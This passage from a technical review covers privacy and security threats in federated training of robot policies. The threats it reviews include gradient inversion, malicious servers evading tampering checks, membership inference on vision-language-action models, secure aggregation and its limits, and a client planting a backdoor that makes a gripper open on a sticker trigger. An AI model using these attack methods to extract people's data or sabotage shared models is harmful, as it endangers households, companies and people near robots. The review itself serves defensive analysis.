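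Clients can also inspect the weights for signs of tampering. Some attacks turn convolutional layers into simple pass-through layers, whose filters have one large number and the rest near zero. To detect attacks like Fishing, a client can compute a separate gradient for each example in a batch and divide the size of the largest by the sum of the sizes of the others. A ratio above 1 in any layer suggests manipulation. In a batch of eight, the ratio is 1/7, or about 0.14, if all the gradients are equally large, and 20/7, or about 2.9, if one is 20 times as large as each of the others.

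Xiang and colleagues claim that EGGV evades detection on the grounds that their altered models scored about the same on this ratio as ordinary untrained ones. This is weak evidence because the ratio detects only an imbalance between examples, and EGGV is designed to strengthen all of them equally. Robbing the Fed also passes the check, as Wang and Li found, although its inserted layer is obvious to anyone who looks at the weights.

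The two papers also disagree about SEER. Xiang and colleagues measured a high ratio for it, while Wang and Li describe it as an attack that the ratio fails to detect.

For attacks that the ratio misses, Wang and Li propose a short trial before each round. The client trains the received model for five steps on 128 of its own examples and tracks the average, spread and largest value of the numbers in the layers that attackers usually target. If any of these moves far outside its earlier range, the client skips the round. The trial took less than a second on a desktop graphics card. In an ordinary ResNet-18, the largest deviations stayed below 4,000 on their scale, while the Fishing attack produced values of nearly 100 billion.

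That result shows that the trial catches a crude attack, which the simple ratio would also have caught. It is little evidence of whether the trial would catch EGGV, and neither paper tests this. Wang and Li's claim that no attack can be both effective and hard to detect remains unproven for attacks like EGGV.

Their other argument is that local training works against any attack hidden in carefully trained weights, because the client overwrites the server's preparation as it trains for its own task. SEER weakens noticeably after as few as five rounds of FedSGD. It also depends on batch normalisation, which links the images in a batch to each other and which transformers do not use. Overwriting should also weaken EGGV, but it should have less effect on Robbing the Fed and Fishing, which were built to withstand several local steps.

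EGGV has another weakness, which Xiang and colleagues report themselves: the leakiest weights often belong to models with low accuracy. A client that tests each model on its own data would notice a sudden drop in accuracy, except in the first round of training from scratch, when every model is inaccurate. An attacker could also try to train for both leakage and accuracy, sacrificing some of one or the other.

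### The conditions in a robot federation

Federations that fine-tune large robot policies meet most of the conditions that make gradient matching hard. Clients took 250 local steps per round in Duan and colleagues' work and 100 in Li and colleagues', whereas the attack on LoRA adapters lost most of the detail with 16 images and two steps. VLA models also commonly take images of 224 by 224 pixels, often from more than one camera. The demonstrations in Duan and colleagues' simulated benchmark average about 160 frames, so even a household that recorded only one would mix more frames than the LoRA attack could separate.

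Robot recordings are also repetitive, which should make individual frames as hard to tell apart as images with the same label. But a mixture of frames from a fixed camera may still show whatever doesn't move. If two frames contain the same shelf, a blend of 80% of one and 20% of the other shows that shelf unchanged. Large batches may therefore hide what was happening at a particular moment better than they hide what the room looks like.

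Other conditions favour the attacker. The server usually chooses the architecture and training settings, and it knows the pretrained policy that all clients start from. An attacker could use large public collections of robot recordings to train a generator or prepare an altered model. The policy's strong pretraining may also help the attacker. A federation that exchanged a gradient after every small batch, to avoid client drift, would lose much of its protection.

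Companies are in a good position to catch a malicious server. If training starts from a published policy, they can compare the first model they receive with the original, number by number. In later rounds they can run each new model on their own demonstrations and look for a sudden rise in the loss. Households can't do either check themselves, because the manufacturer of a home robot typically writes the robot's software and also runs the server, so it would be checking its own server.

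## What could updates and finished models from robots give away?

The attacks described so far mostly reconstruct individual photographs or sentences, but robots record continuous sequences that combine several kinds of data. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, lists depth maps, touch signals, force readings, trajectories, household layouts and interaction histories alongside images and audio.

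Some robot data should be easier to reconstruct than a photograph. The position of an arm with seven joints is only seven numbers, compared with about 150,000 for a small colour photograph. Each reading also limits what the next one can be. If a joint can turn at most 5 degrees between readings, an attacker can discard any guess in which it jumps from 30 degrees to 90.

Repeated routines add to the risk. If a robot vacuum cleans whenever the residents go out, the times of its movements reveal their schedule even if it has no camera. An attacker also gets many chances to learn the same fact about a home that contributes to many training rounds.

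### Actions and rewards in a gradient

*Privacy Risks in Reinforcement Learning for Household Robots* (Li, Ding and Zhao, 2023) used gradient matching against simulated home robots. Each robot chose among seven movements to get a better view of an object. Its network received a colour image, a depth image and the object's position in the picture.

With Q-learning, the gradient reveals the robot's action directly. The network predicts a value for every action, but the loss depends only on the value of the action taken. In the earlier Q-learning example, the prediction was 5 and the target was 6.4, so the last layer's bias gradient is 2 × (5 − 6.4) = −2.8 for that action and zero for the other six. An attacker can see which action the robot took and that the prediction was 1.4 too low. After reconstructing the images, the attacker can run them through the network to get the prediction, 5, and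 add 1.4 to get the target.

The attack identified the action correctly in all 240 tests, which covered 120 room layouts, and its estimates of the target were off by about 1% or less on average. The images were less exact:

| Training method | Colour image | Depth image | Depth image, robot without a colour camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 21.0 dB | 23.2 dB | 26.5 dB |
| Training a policy directly | 17.1 dB | 18.6 dB | 37.2 dB |

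The rooms were recognisable at 21 dB, where the typical pixel error is about 9%. Leaving out the colour camera, which a manufacturer might do to protect residents, made the depth images easier to reconstruct because the attacker had fewer values to find. Depth images can reveal the size of a room and the distance to the furniture.

The conditions favoured the attacker because each gradient came from a single moment and the network was untrained. Li, Ding and Zhao acknowledge that the attack needs small batches.

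### Many experiences fit one gradient

*Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (He and Anle, December 2025) addresses the further problem that a reconstruction can match the gradient perfectly and still show an experience that never happened. He and Anle call it the first study of data reconstruction in federated reinforcement learning, although Li, Ding and Zhao's attack is two years older.

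An experience consists of a situation *s*, an action *a*, a reward *r* and the next situation *s*′. Apart from a constant factor, its gradient is

(*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *y*) ∇*Q*(*s*, *a*), where *y* = *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′).

The reward and the next situation affect the gradient only through the target *y*. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 and a best next value of 6 give a target of 6.4. So do a reward of 2.8 and a next value of 4, or a reward of −0.8 and a next value of 8. Many different next situations can also have the same best value. The attacker therefore cannot tell from the gradient alone which reward and next situation the robot actually encountered.

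He and Anle's attack therefore adds three penalties to ordinary gradient matching:

- The first grows as the reconstructed situation moves away from the average situation in the attacker's sample data.
- The second applies to rewards outside the range that the task allows.
- The third is ‖*f*(*s*, *a*) − *s*′‖², where *f* is a model of the robot's dynamics that predicts the next situation from the current one and the action.

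Suppose a robot is 2 metres along a corridor and drives forward, and the dynamics model predicts it will reach 2.5 metres. A guess of 6 metres gets a penalty of 3.5² = 12.25, while a guess of 2.5 metres gets none. If the best value at 2.5 metres is 6, the reward must be 6.4 − 0.9 × 6 = 1.

The reconstructed next position then comes largely from the attacker's dynamics model, not the client's data. If someone stepped in front of the robot and it stopped at 2.1 metres, the attack might still reconstruct 2.5 metres and adjust the reward to fit. Unusual events are often the most private, and they are also the hardest for this attack to recover correctly. He and Anle prove that the penalties reduce the set of possible answers, but not that only the true one is left.

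### What the attacker has to know

The attacker in these experiments has the shared network and the gradients that individual clients upload. It also has 2,000 to 3,000 of a million training experiences (about 0.3%), which it uses to calculate the average situation and train the dynamics model.

Training the dynamics model on more than 3,000 experiences helped only slightly. With a simulated two-legged walker, the attack recovered 77% of the actions without a dynamics model, 88% with one trained on 3,000 experiences and 91% with one trained on the full million. But when He and Anle calculated the average situation from only 500 experiences, the attack did worse than with no average at all.

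Giving the attacker a 0.3% sample is a stronger assumption than the small percentage suggests, because the sample comes from the same simulated world as the client's data and shows what the client's surroundings look like. A vacuum manufacturer could easily record 3,000 steps in a test flat and learn how its robot moves, but it would learn little about a customer's home from the average picture of that flat.

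### Results on control and driving tasks

He and Anle tested the attack on Atari video games, simulated walking robots, a simple grid puzzle and a driving task, with three clients training together in each case. The driving task is the game *Car Racing*, which shows a car on a track from above, so its images are very different from those of a real vehicle's camera. The attack reconstructed the game's images and actions better than four attacks designed for ordinary federated learning, but its reward estimates were about as accurate as theirs.

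On the games *Pong* and *Qbert*, it reached 46.3 and 51.3 dB and recovered 93% and 89% of the actions. Without the penalty based on the average situation, it reached about 40 dB on both games and recovered 85% and 81% of the actions. These scores look much better than the results for photographs because a game screen changes little from one frame to the next, so the average screen is already a good guess.

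The attack quickly became harder as batches grew. On *Pong*, the mean squared error of the reconstructed screens was 0.000008 for a single experience and 0.044 for ten, and attacks on more than three experiences often produced only noise. On a simulated one-legged robot whose state is a short list of numbers, the error was only 0.0003 for ten experiences, and the attack took about a minute and a half. An attacker may therefore be able to recover joint readings from batches large enough to hide camera images. This does not show that the readings could be recovered from an update computed over hundreds of steps, which He and Anle did not test.

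The researchers also ran the attack from ten random starting points to see whether the results agreed. The average distance between the runs fell by 62% on the game *Breakout*, but by only 19% on a simulated four-legged robot. Even close agreement would be weak evidence of accuracy, because all the runs use the same penalties and could contain the same error.

### Video

*Images in Motion* (Rasul, Alqobaisi and colleagues, 2025) studied whether gradients can leak video. It used three surveillance videos from a public collection of crime footage: one with a fixed camera, one with slight camera movement and one with frequent movement. The attacker was another participant who could see each client's gradients.

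Rasul and colleagues shrank each frame from 240 by 320 pixels to 32 by 32 before training, which removed almost 99% of the pixels. The client then computed a separate gradient for every frame on a small network of a type known to be vulnerable. The researchers report that the attack, which used Zhu and colleagues' 2019 method, recovered the whole sequence of small frames one by one.

They then enlarged the frames to 128 by 128 pixels with software that adds plausible detail. In some tests, the software could copy textures from one or more genuine frames of the same video. On a scale where 1 means identical, similarity to the original video rose only slightly, from 0.20–0.29 before enlargement to at most 0.23–0.32 after it. Providing more than one genuine frame made almost no difference.

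Rasul and colleagues point out that neighbouring frames overlap so much that an attacker could rebuild a video from only a few of them. Their experiment doesn't test this, because the attacker had a gradient for every frame.

### Does a frozen feature extractor help?

Video systems often pass frames through a pretrained network, called a feature extractor, and train only a small classifier on its output. The client's gradient then depends on these features instead of directly on the pixels. An attacker would have to recover the features and then turn them back into a picture.

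The attack failed at the first step for the crime videos, even after 20,000 search iterations. To find out why, Rasul and colleagues ran three older attacks on small photographs. Two of them recovered the features when the classifier was simple, but not when it was moderately complex. When the client trained a similarly complex classifier directly on the photographs, however, the same two attacks could recover the photographs. The third attack failed in every case.

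Li, Er and colleagues also froze the image-processing part of the model in their SmolVLA clients, as did Duan and colleagues in their GR00T clients. This may protect the clients' images, but the evidence comes from attacks published in 2019 and 2020. Freezing that part also doesn't hide the recorded actions, which the trained part of the policy learns to reproduce.

### No published inversion of a VLA client's update

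No published attack appears to reconstruct a robot's recordings from a VLA client's update. *SoK*, which reviews 96 papers and was last updated in June 2026, lists several privacy risks for the models themselves, but no reconstruction from a client's update. *From bits to atoms* names gradient inversion and trajectory reconstruction among the threats to robot models, and cites work on household reinforcement learning as evidence.

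The closest result comes from Badiya and colleagues, who tried their November 2026 attack on SigLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. π0.5 uses a network from the same family to process its camera images. The client trained on four small images at a time, and the attacker knew the captions. The reconstructions were clearly better than those from Jeon and colleagues' older attack.

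A VLA update would be harder to invert. The attacker would need to recover several camera views, joint readings and a sequence of actions together, from an update that usually combines many local training steps. π0.5 also mixes random noise into the recorded actions during training, which the attacker would have to account for without seeing it. But nobody knows how much a VLA update leaks, because no one has made a serious attempt to invert one.

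### Inference without reconstruction

An attacker may want to learn only one fact about the training data. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether the data included a particular record, for example whether a competitor trained on a certain demonstration. In property inference, the attacker tries to learn some general feature of the data, such as whether they show a child's toys in a home.

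*Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018), presented at a leading security conference in 2019, demonstrated both attacks on shared updates. Any useful model reveals something about the world. For example, a policy that opens drawers must reveal where drawers usually have handles. Melis, Song and colleagues count what a model reveals as a privacy leak when it lets an attacker learn more about the training examples than about other examples of the same kind.

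The property attack needs example data with and without the property. To detect toys, an attacker would compute updates on recordings from rooms with and without toys, then train a classifier to tell the two kinds of update apart. The attacker could then apply the classifier to updates from a real client.

In several of the results, the attacker learned things unrelated to the shared model's task. While clients trained a model to classify people in photographs by gender, the attacker could tell whether a particular person appeared in a batch. The attack scored 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even when half of the photographs showed other people. The attacker also inferred doctors' specialities without error from a model learning whether reviews of the doctors were positive. In a separate test, the attacker looked for records of people's visited locations that were in the training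 data. It found all of them, and 99% of the records it identified were correct.

Melis and colleagues could also detect when a property first appeared. In a robot federation, such an attack might reveal when a factory started handling a new product or when a baby arrived in a home.

Averaging many clients' updates gave some protection. The attacks on images became less accurate with more than about a dozen participants, but many people who wrote reviews could still be identified among 30. FedAvg also reduced what the attacker could see, although some attacks still worked. A few companies training together would be in the range where Melis and colleagues' attacks worked best.

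### Following a record over many rounds

Newer membership attacks compare clients and follow them over time, including two described in *United We Defend* (2026). FTA measures how quickly the model's loss or confidence on a record changes from round to round. FedMIA uses the other clients' updates to estimate what the measurements would be if the target client had not trained on the record.

Suppose a server's operator wants to know whether client 1 trained on a certain demonstration. The demonstration's loss is 0.46, 0.50 and 0.54 under three other clients' models, but 0.20 under client 1's. That is 0.30 below the average of the other three, more than seven times their standard deviation, which is strong evidence that client 1 trained on the demonstration if the clients have similar data.

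Robot clients often have different tasks, which could make this test unreliable. If client 1 is the only site that stacks cups, its model will probably have the lowest loss on any cup-stacking demonstration, including one it has never seen. The server might then wrongly conclude that client 1 trained on that demonstration while still learning that client 1 stacks cups, which may be more valuable to keep secret.

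*Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that an ordinary client can also make such inferences, using only the successive shared models. According to *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026), membership leaks more when a model overfits or when its training data are limited or vary between clients. Robot federations often meet all these conditions.

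### Could calibration identify a site?

A client that looks only at the shared model may learn that some participant handles glass bottles, but not which one. The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) describes attacks that try to infer which participant some data came from.

Hand-calibrated robot arms might make a site easier to recognise from its updates. This is an inference, and no study seems to have tested it. A site with an offset like the one between two of Duan and colleagues' sites would push the shared policy in the same direction every round. Someone who had seen that site's recordings elsewhere, perhaps in a public dataset, might recognise the pattern. Recalibration would remove the pattern, and many arms of the same model may have similar offsets, so it might not point to a single site.

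Operators may leave similar traces in the way they move, but the evidence for this is weak. In *Agentic Surgical AI*, Zhan and Moore (2025) trained a model to predict surgeons' gestures and gave it a numerical code for each surgeon, based on an identity number and a skill score. A classifier perfectly distinguished these codes from artificial ones. *SoK* cites this as evidence that such models can fingerprint individuals. However, the codes contained the surgeons' identities from the start, and the test didn't try to identify anyone from their movements.

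### What a finished policy remembers

A finished model can leak information about its training data even if the updates are hidden. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* that an outsider can often tell from a VLA policy's actions alone which demonstrations it was trained on.

The researchers fine-tuned three policies on half of the demonstrations in each LIBERO suite and kept the other half for comparison. The main attack gives the policy the images and instruction from a demonstration and compares its actions with the recorded ones. If the operator moved the gripper 3 cm, a policy that trained on the demonstration might move it 2.95 cm, while one that didn't might move it 2.6 cm. Both movements could work equally well. A second attack ignores the recorded actions and measures only how smooth the policy's own sequence of actions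 is, on the theory that the policy moves more steadily in demonstrations it trained on.

| Average score (0.5 is guessing) | OpenVLA | π0-FAST | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing actions at one moment | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Comparing actions over a whole demonstration | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Smoothness over a whole demonstration | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

Comparing actions over a whole demonstration worked almost perfectly against all three policies, because small differences at each moment add up. The smoothness attack was reliable only against OpenVLA, the oldest of the three.

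False accusations matter if a company wants to use such a test as evidence that someone trained on its data. At a limit of one false alarm per thousand, comparing single moments identified only 2% to 11% of π0.5's training examples, depending on the suite. Comparing whole demonstrations worked far better, but Peng and colleagues tested only 100 demonstrations that the policy had not trained on, which is too few to measure a false-alarm rate below 1%.

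The leak appeared early in training. With OpenVLA on one suite, the single-moment score rose from 0.50 before fine-tuning to 0.80 after 1,000 steps and 0.91 after 3,000. The policy's success rate also rose, from 60% at 1,000 steps to around 70% later, so stopping training early enough to prevent the leak would produce a worse policy.

Once the policy was finished, adding noise to the robot's actions or rounding them also sharply reduced task success. Randomly switching off parts of the network while the robot worked gave the best compromise, lowering the score from about 0.92 to 0.72 with a success rate of 67%.

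### How serious is membership inference for robots?

To infer whether a demonstration was used in training, an attacker needs its images and instruction, and the strongest attack also requires the recorded actions. Li, Ding and Zhao considered this kind of membership inference less important for robots than reconstruction, because outsiders rarely have recordings from someone's bedroom. Peng and colleagues see more danger, since a positive result could confirm that a policy had learned from a particular household routine or episode of patient care.

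Which view is reasonable depends on the client. Running this test requires a copy of the data, so a stranger can't run it on a family's recordings without having them, but a former employee or business partner who kept a copy of a company's demonstrations can run it on those. The company can also use the test to check whether a competitor trained on its data without permission.

Peng and colleagues trained their policies centrally, and no comparable test of a federated VLA policy seems to exist. Averaging might weaken the signal in the final model if it cancels what only one client has memorised, as Duan and colleagues suggested for object positions. But averaging would not protect a client from an honest-but-curious server in FedAvg, because the server can add each client's update to the shared model to get that client's own policy. That policy has been fine-tuned on the client's small dataset,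 which is very close to the situation in which the attack worked almost perfectly.

A finished policy can also reveal private facts to someone who has no recordings. Li, Ding and Zhao cite a 2019 attack that used only a finished navigation policy to search for the map it had trained on. The attack worked on policies trained on a single map. A vacuum that adapts to one home could have such a policy, but a model shared by thousands of homes would not fit that description. Personalised household robots can store preferences even more directly. *SoK* cites TidyBot, which uses a language model to turn a few examples into general rules about where a person's belongings go.

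### When is a model anonymous?

In Europe, leakage from a finished model can determine whether data protection law applies to it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded in a December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone using reasonably likely means could identify people in the training data from it, or extract their data by querying it. Regulators judge this case by case, and can consider how well the model resists membership inference and reconstruction. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymised data may be personal for one organisation but not for another that has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. Two months later, the European Commission proposed writing a similar test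 into the law. Under such a test, the same policy might count as personal data for a manufacturer that still has the household recordings, but as anonymous for a customer that has only the robot. Data protection law covers only information about people, so it does not protect a factory's trade secrets.

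## Does hiding each participant's update solve the problem?

Hiding individual updates solves only part of the problem. FedAvg needs only the weighted sum of the updates, but that sum can still leak information, especially when few companies contribute to it. Faulty or malicious updates are also harder to reject if the server receives only the sum.

### Masks that cancel

Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues describe secure aggregation, the best-known protocol for hiding updates, in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2017). Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. The client listed first adds the mask to its update, and the other subtracts it from its own.

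Suppose three clients have updates of 2, 5 and −1. Clients 1 and 2 share a mask of 7, clients 1 and 3 share −3, and clients 2 and 3 share 4.

| Client | Update | Calculation | Server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 + 7 + (−3) | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 − 7 + 4 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 − (−3) − 4 | −2 |
| Sum | 6 | | 6 |

Each mask enters the sum once with a plus and once with a minus, so the server gets the correct total of 6.

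With masks this small, the server could guess roughly how large each update is. Real clients therefore convert their updates to whole numbers, draw masks from the whole range, and wrap around at the end of the range, as a clock does. Each masked number is then equally likely to be anything in the range, whatever the update was. With a range of 100, client 3 would send 98 instead of −2, and the total would be 106, which wraps around to 6.

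An update contains millions of numbers, and each needs a mask. To avoid sending each other lists that long, each pair of clients agrees on a short secret, the seed, and both expand it into the same list of random-looking numbers. They agree on the seed by exchanging public keys through the server, which cannot compute the seed from those keys.

The protocol can also hide how much data each client has. Each client multiplies its update by its number of examples and sends both the result and the number in masked form. The server divides the sum of the weighted updates by the total number of examples to get the weighted average.

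### When a client drops out

If client 3 loses its connection after the others have added their masks, the server receives only 6 and 2. These add up to 8, but the two clients' actual updates add up to 7. The extra 1 comes from the masks they shared with client 3 (−3 and 4), which no longer cancel.

To prepare for dropouts, each client splits the secret key behind its masks into shares and gives one to every other client. A simple way to split the secret 4 is to choose a line with height 4 at *x* = 0, such as 4 + 3*x*, and hand out its points at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, whose heights are 7, 10 and 13. Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret, but a single point is compatible with every possible secret. When client 3 drops out, the others send their shares of its key to the server, which uses them to recalculate the leftover masks and subtract them.

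This creates a new risk, because client 3 may only have been slow. If its masked update of −2 arrives after the server has recovered the masks, the server can calculate −2 − 3 + 4 = −1, which is client 3's actual update. A malicious server could get the same result by falsely reporting that client 3 had dropped out.

Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each client add a second, private mask and split that into shares as well. With a private mask of 10, client 3 sends 8, and removing the pairwise masks leaves 9, which doesn't reveal the update. For each client, the server may ask for shares of the pairwise key if the client has dropped out, or of the private mask if it has not. Honest clients never hand over both kinds of share for the same client. The clients also sign the list of survivors and check one another's signatures, to stop the server from giving different clients different lists.

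### What masking costs

Masking adds little traffic when updates are large and clients are few. With about a thousand clients, a million values per update and 16 bits per value, Bonawitz and colleagues calculate that each client transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would without masking. By the same formula, four companies sharing a large policy would each transfer only about 12.5% more, because the sum of four 16-bit numbers needs 18 bits and the keys add almost no data.

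The computation is also manageable for a few companies. In the 2017 prototype, each of 500 clients took about 0.7 seconds to mask 100,000 values. At that speed, a client in a federation of four would take around three minutes on one processor core to mask a full update to the 3.2-billion-parameter π0.5, and a few seconds to mask a LoRA update.

Dropouts slow the server in large federations because it has to recalculate the masks each missing client shared with every remaining client. With 1,000 clients and 100,000 values, the server needed 5 seconds when everyone finished, 3 minutes when 10% dropped out and 7 minutes when 30% did. Gascón and Raykova write in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (2026) that Google's use of such protocols remained limited because phones had to stay online for several exchanges. This is less of a problem for companies with permanent connections. *FederBoost*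 (2020), a method for training decision trees across organisations, uses a simpler protocol because it assumes that large organisations will not drop out.

### Why a few companies get less protection

With two clients, secure aggregation doesn't hide either client's update from the other, because each can subtract its own update from the sum. If the sum is 7 and one client's update is 2, the other's must be 5. With three clients, any two can combine their updates and subtract them from the sum to get the third's. No cryptography can prevent this, because the clients use only the sum and their own updates.

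The server can also collude with clients, who may give it their shares of other clients' keys. Federations can guard against this by requiring more shares to recover a key, but then they can tolerate fewer dropouts. If *n* clients take part, *c* of them collude with a cheating server and it takes *t* shares to recover a key, Bonawitz and colleagues prove that the protocol is secure when 2*t* > *n* + *c*. For five companies, that gives:

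| Shares needed | Dropouts tolerated | Colluding companies tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 |

The formula would allow a fourth colluding company in the last row, but four companies can always calculate the fifth's update by subtraction. If the server follows the protocol, *LightSecAgg* (2021) sets a weaker condition, that *n* minus the number of dropouts must be greater than *c*, so five companies could tolerate two dropouts and two colluders at once. If a robot manufacturer runs the server and also takes part as a client, the federation should count it as a colluder from the start.

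Even without collusion, the sum of the updates may contain enough information for an attack. Shrikanth and colleagues' attack on text uses only successive versions of the shared model, so secure aggregation would not have stopped it.

Larger groups give better protection. *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022) proves an upper limit on how much the sum of the updates can reveal about one client's data. The limit is inversely proportional to the number of clients, so, all else equal, it is 250 times higher for four companies than for 1,000 phones. It also rises with the number of training rounds.

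Secure aggregation is meant to hide which member contributed what, but in a small robot federation this may be easy to guess. If the sum of the updates shows that someone is training a robot to handle glass vials, and only one member makes vials, whoever runs the server can tell whose data it is.

Changes in who takes part can expose individual clients too. Suppose the sum is 6 with all three clients and 7 in the next round without client 3. If the other two send similar updates in both rounds, client 3's update was about −1. *Gradient Disaggregation* (2021) compares sums from many rounds, inferring who took part in each from records of how often each client participates. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) finds that an attacker who wants one fact does better by isolating the features relevant to it than by reconstructing whole updates.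 A federation can block this comparison between rounds by having every company take part in every round.

All of this assumes that the server hasn't tampered with the model it sends to clients. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed that a malicious server can bypass secure aggregation no matter how many clients take part.

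### Adding encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. As a toy example, suppose clients "encrypt" an update *x* as 2ˣ. The updates 2, 5 and −1 become 4, 32 and 0.5. The server multiplies these to get 64, which is 2⁶, so the updates sum to 6. Real schemes add randomness and use secret keys, so nobody without the key can read the updates.

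The difficulty is deciding who holds the key, since a key that decrypts the total can usually also decrypt each update. The clients can divide the key among themselves so that several of them must cooperate to decrypt anything. In 2017, Bonawitz and colleagues rejected this approach for phones because setting up the divided keys required either a trusted outsider or a resource-intensive protocol.

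Google has since found a more efficient way to gather statistics. In the protocol that Gascón and Raykova describe, each phone sends one encrypted message. When the server adds up the messages, their encryption keys add up too, so a combined key can decrypt only the total. Small committees of phones hold the information needed for this key. Google is using the system to measure how well Android's on-device safety features work, but not yet to train models.

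Homomorphic encryption can also support operations beyond addition, but these soon require a lot of computation, especially comparing two encrypted numbers. Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) judge in *PRoVeFL* that several recent systems for federated learning need too much computation to be ready for adoption. If the server ends up with only the sum of the updates, that sum reveals as much as it does with masks.

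### Google's system of 2026

Secure hardware shields a computation from the machine's operator and uses attestation to prove which program it is running. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a secret key tied to the chip, so a client can check the program before sending any data.

Google's keyboard system is the most developed example for training. Daly and colleagues announced it on 2 October 2026. Google had presented a system with a similar name a year earlier, which Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, describe as a way of analysing how people use AI features. The 2026 system trains models, in five steps:

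1. A phone requests an encryption key from a key service, which itself runs in secure hardware. The phone checks that a public log lists the service's software.
2. The phone also checks that the log contains the access policy, which includes the complete text of the program allowed to process the data.
3. The phone encrypts its training data, binds them to that policy and uploads them once.
4. The key service gives the decryption key only to hardware that can prove it is running the listed program.
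5. The program trains the model and releases only results to which it has added protective noise, the subject of the next section.

Moving training off the phones let the system use data from many more people. For a Japanese keyboard model, the old system trained for 38 days and used 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received one but couldn't finish it. The new system collected data from 17.8 million phones in about six days and used all of it.

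An English model took three weeks to train, compared with two months for its predecessor. In a test with 3.5 million phones per group, people typed about as fast and corrected about as many suggestions as before, although the new model had a stricter privacy guarantee. These gains come from both the hardware and collecting all the data before training starts.

The system still can't train models nearly as large as most robot policies. The policy π0.5 is about 320 times larger than the largest model Daly and colleagues have used it for, which had 10 million parameters. They expect that much larger models will need graphics processors in the secure machines and faster communication between those machines. The decryption keys also expire, so if they last 30 days and collection takes six, training must finish in the remaining 24.

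If these limits can be overcome, the approach could suit robots well. In Duan and colleagues' simulated benchmark, each of eight clients had about 34,000 frames, which would take about 10 gigabytes if stored uncompressed at 224 by 224 pixels from two cameras. That is less than the 724 gigabytes for 100 rounds of full updates, or the 24 gigabytes for LoRA updates. A program inside the secure hardware could also train on all the recordings together, which would avoid client drift and might close the gap between federated and centralised policies on real arms. No one seems to have tried this with robot data.

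### When the hardware fails

A failure of the secure hardware would expose the recordings themselves. Google's system runs on AMD and Intel processors, and researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in this kind of hardware. In October 2025, AMD confirmed in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* that researchers had compromised encrypted data by placing a device on the connection between processor and memory. AMD does not plan a fix, because its protection was not designed to withstand physical attacks. Whoever runs the server has physical access to it, so a company that mistrusts the operator may want an independent data centre to host it.

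*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports an attack that uses only software, without physical access, to extract the secret that attestation relies on from AMD's EPYC Milan server processor. Someone with that secret could fake the proof that an approved program is running. Other attacks infer data from side channels, such as memory access patterns or power use. Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to find more of these, so their statistics system keeps individual messages encrypted even inside the secure hardware.

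*Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2026) points out that the hardware also has to protect what it stores between training rounds. Otherwise an operator could restart training from an old copy, have the program release the same round again with different noise, and average the two versions to remove some of the noise. Google's key service therefore keeps track of the latest release. If a program that releases a model every 10 rounds crashes in round 206, it can resume from rounds 200 to 205 but no earlier.

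### Rejecting an update that the server cannot see

Suppose four clients propose to change a gripper's closing force by 1, 1, 1 and 97, and the last number comes from a faulty sensor. The average is 25, which could crush whatever the robot picks up. A server that receives all four numbers can use the median, 1, or flag the fourth client's robot for inspection. With secure aggregation, the server receives only the total, 100, which would be the same if all four clients had proposed 25.

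Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol does not check what clients submit. The server can notice an absurd total and repeat the round with other clients, but it will probably miss a client that merely doubles its update. If the server in a federation of four tried to find the client responsible by leaving out one at a time, it could also calculate individual updates by subtraction.

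A malicious client can do subtler damage by planting a backdoor in the model. For example, it might train the policy to open the gripper when a yellow sticker is in view and behave normally otherwise. The policy would pass ordinary tests and could later drop a heavy part on someone. In federated reinforcement learning, *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that an attacker who interferes only at selected moments can do more damage than one who interferes constantly.

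Even a server that can see the updates may fail to pick out the bad ones. The usual filters flag updates that differ from the rest, but honest robot sites also differ a lot. In an experiment with 5 malicious clients out of 20, *FedStrategist* (2025) found that the Krum filter failed completely when the clients' data were very different. A filter might also reject the update from the only site whose robots have learned to handle glass, while accepting a carefully disguised attack.

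Secure aggregation also rules out several of the robot training methods described earlier. The server needs individual updates to group similar clients, as in *FedDRMan*, or to keep each client's adapter as a separate expert, as in Zhang and colleagues' RoboFL. Li and colleagues' ADMM method should still work, because its server only calculates an average.

### Checking hidden updates

A client can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its update follows certain rules without revealing the update. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) describes proofs that an update stays below a maximum size or that the client carried out a training step correctly. In 2017, Bonawitz and colleagues estimated that a single such proof would take more work than their whole protocol. Newer proofs take less work, but they still add to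 what clients must do.

A limit on the size of each update reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it. If the limit is 5, the client with an update of 97 cannot take part, and each of the four clients can contribute at most 1.25 to the average. But a client can send poisoned updates that stay under the limit in every round, and their effects can add up over time.

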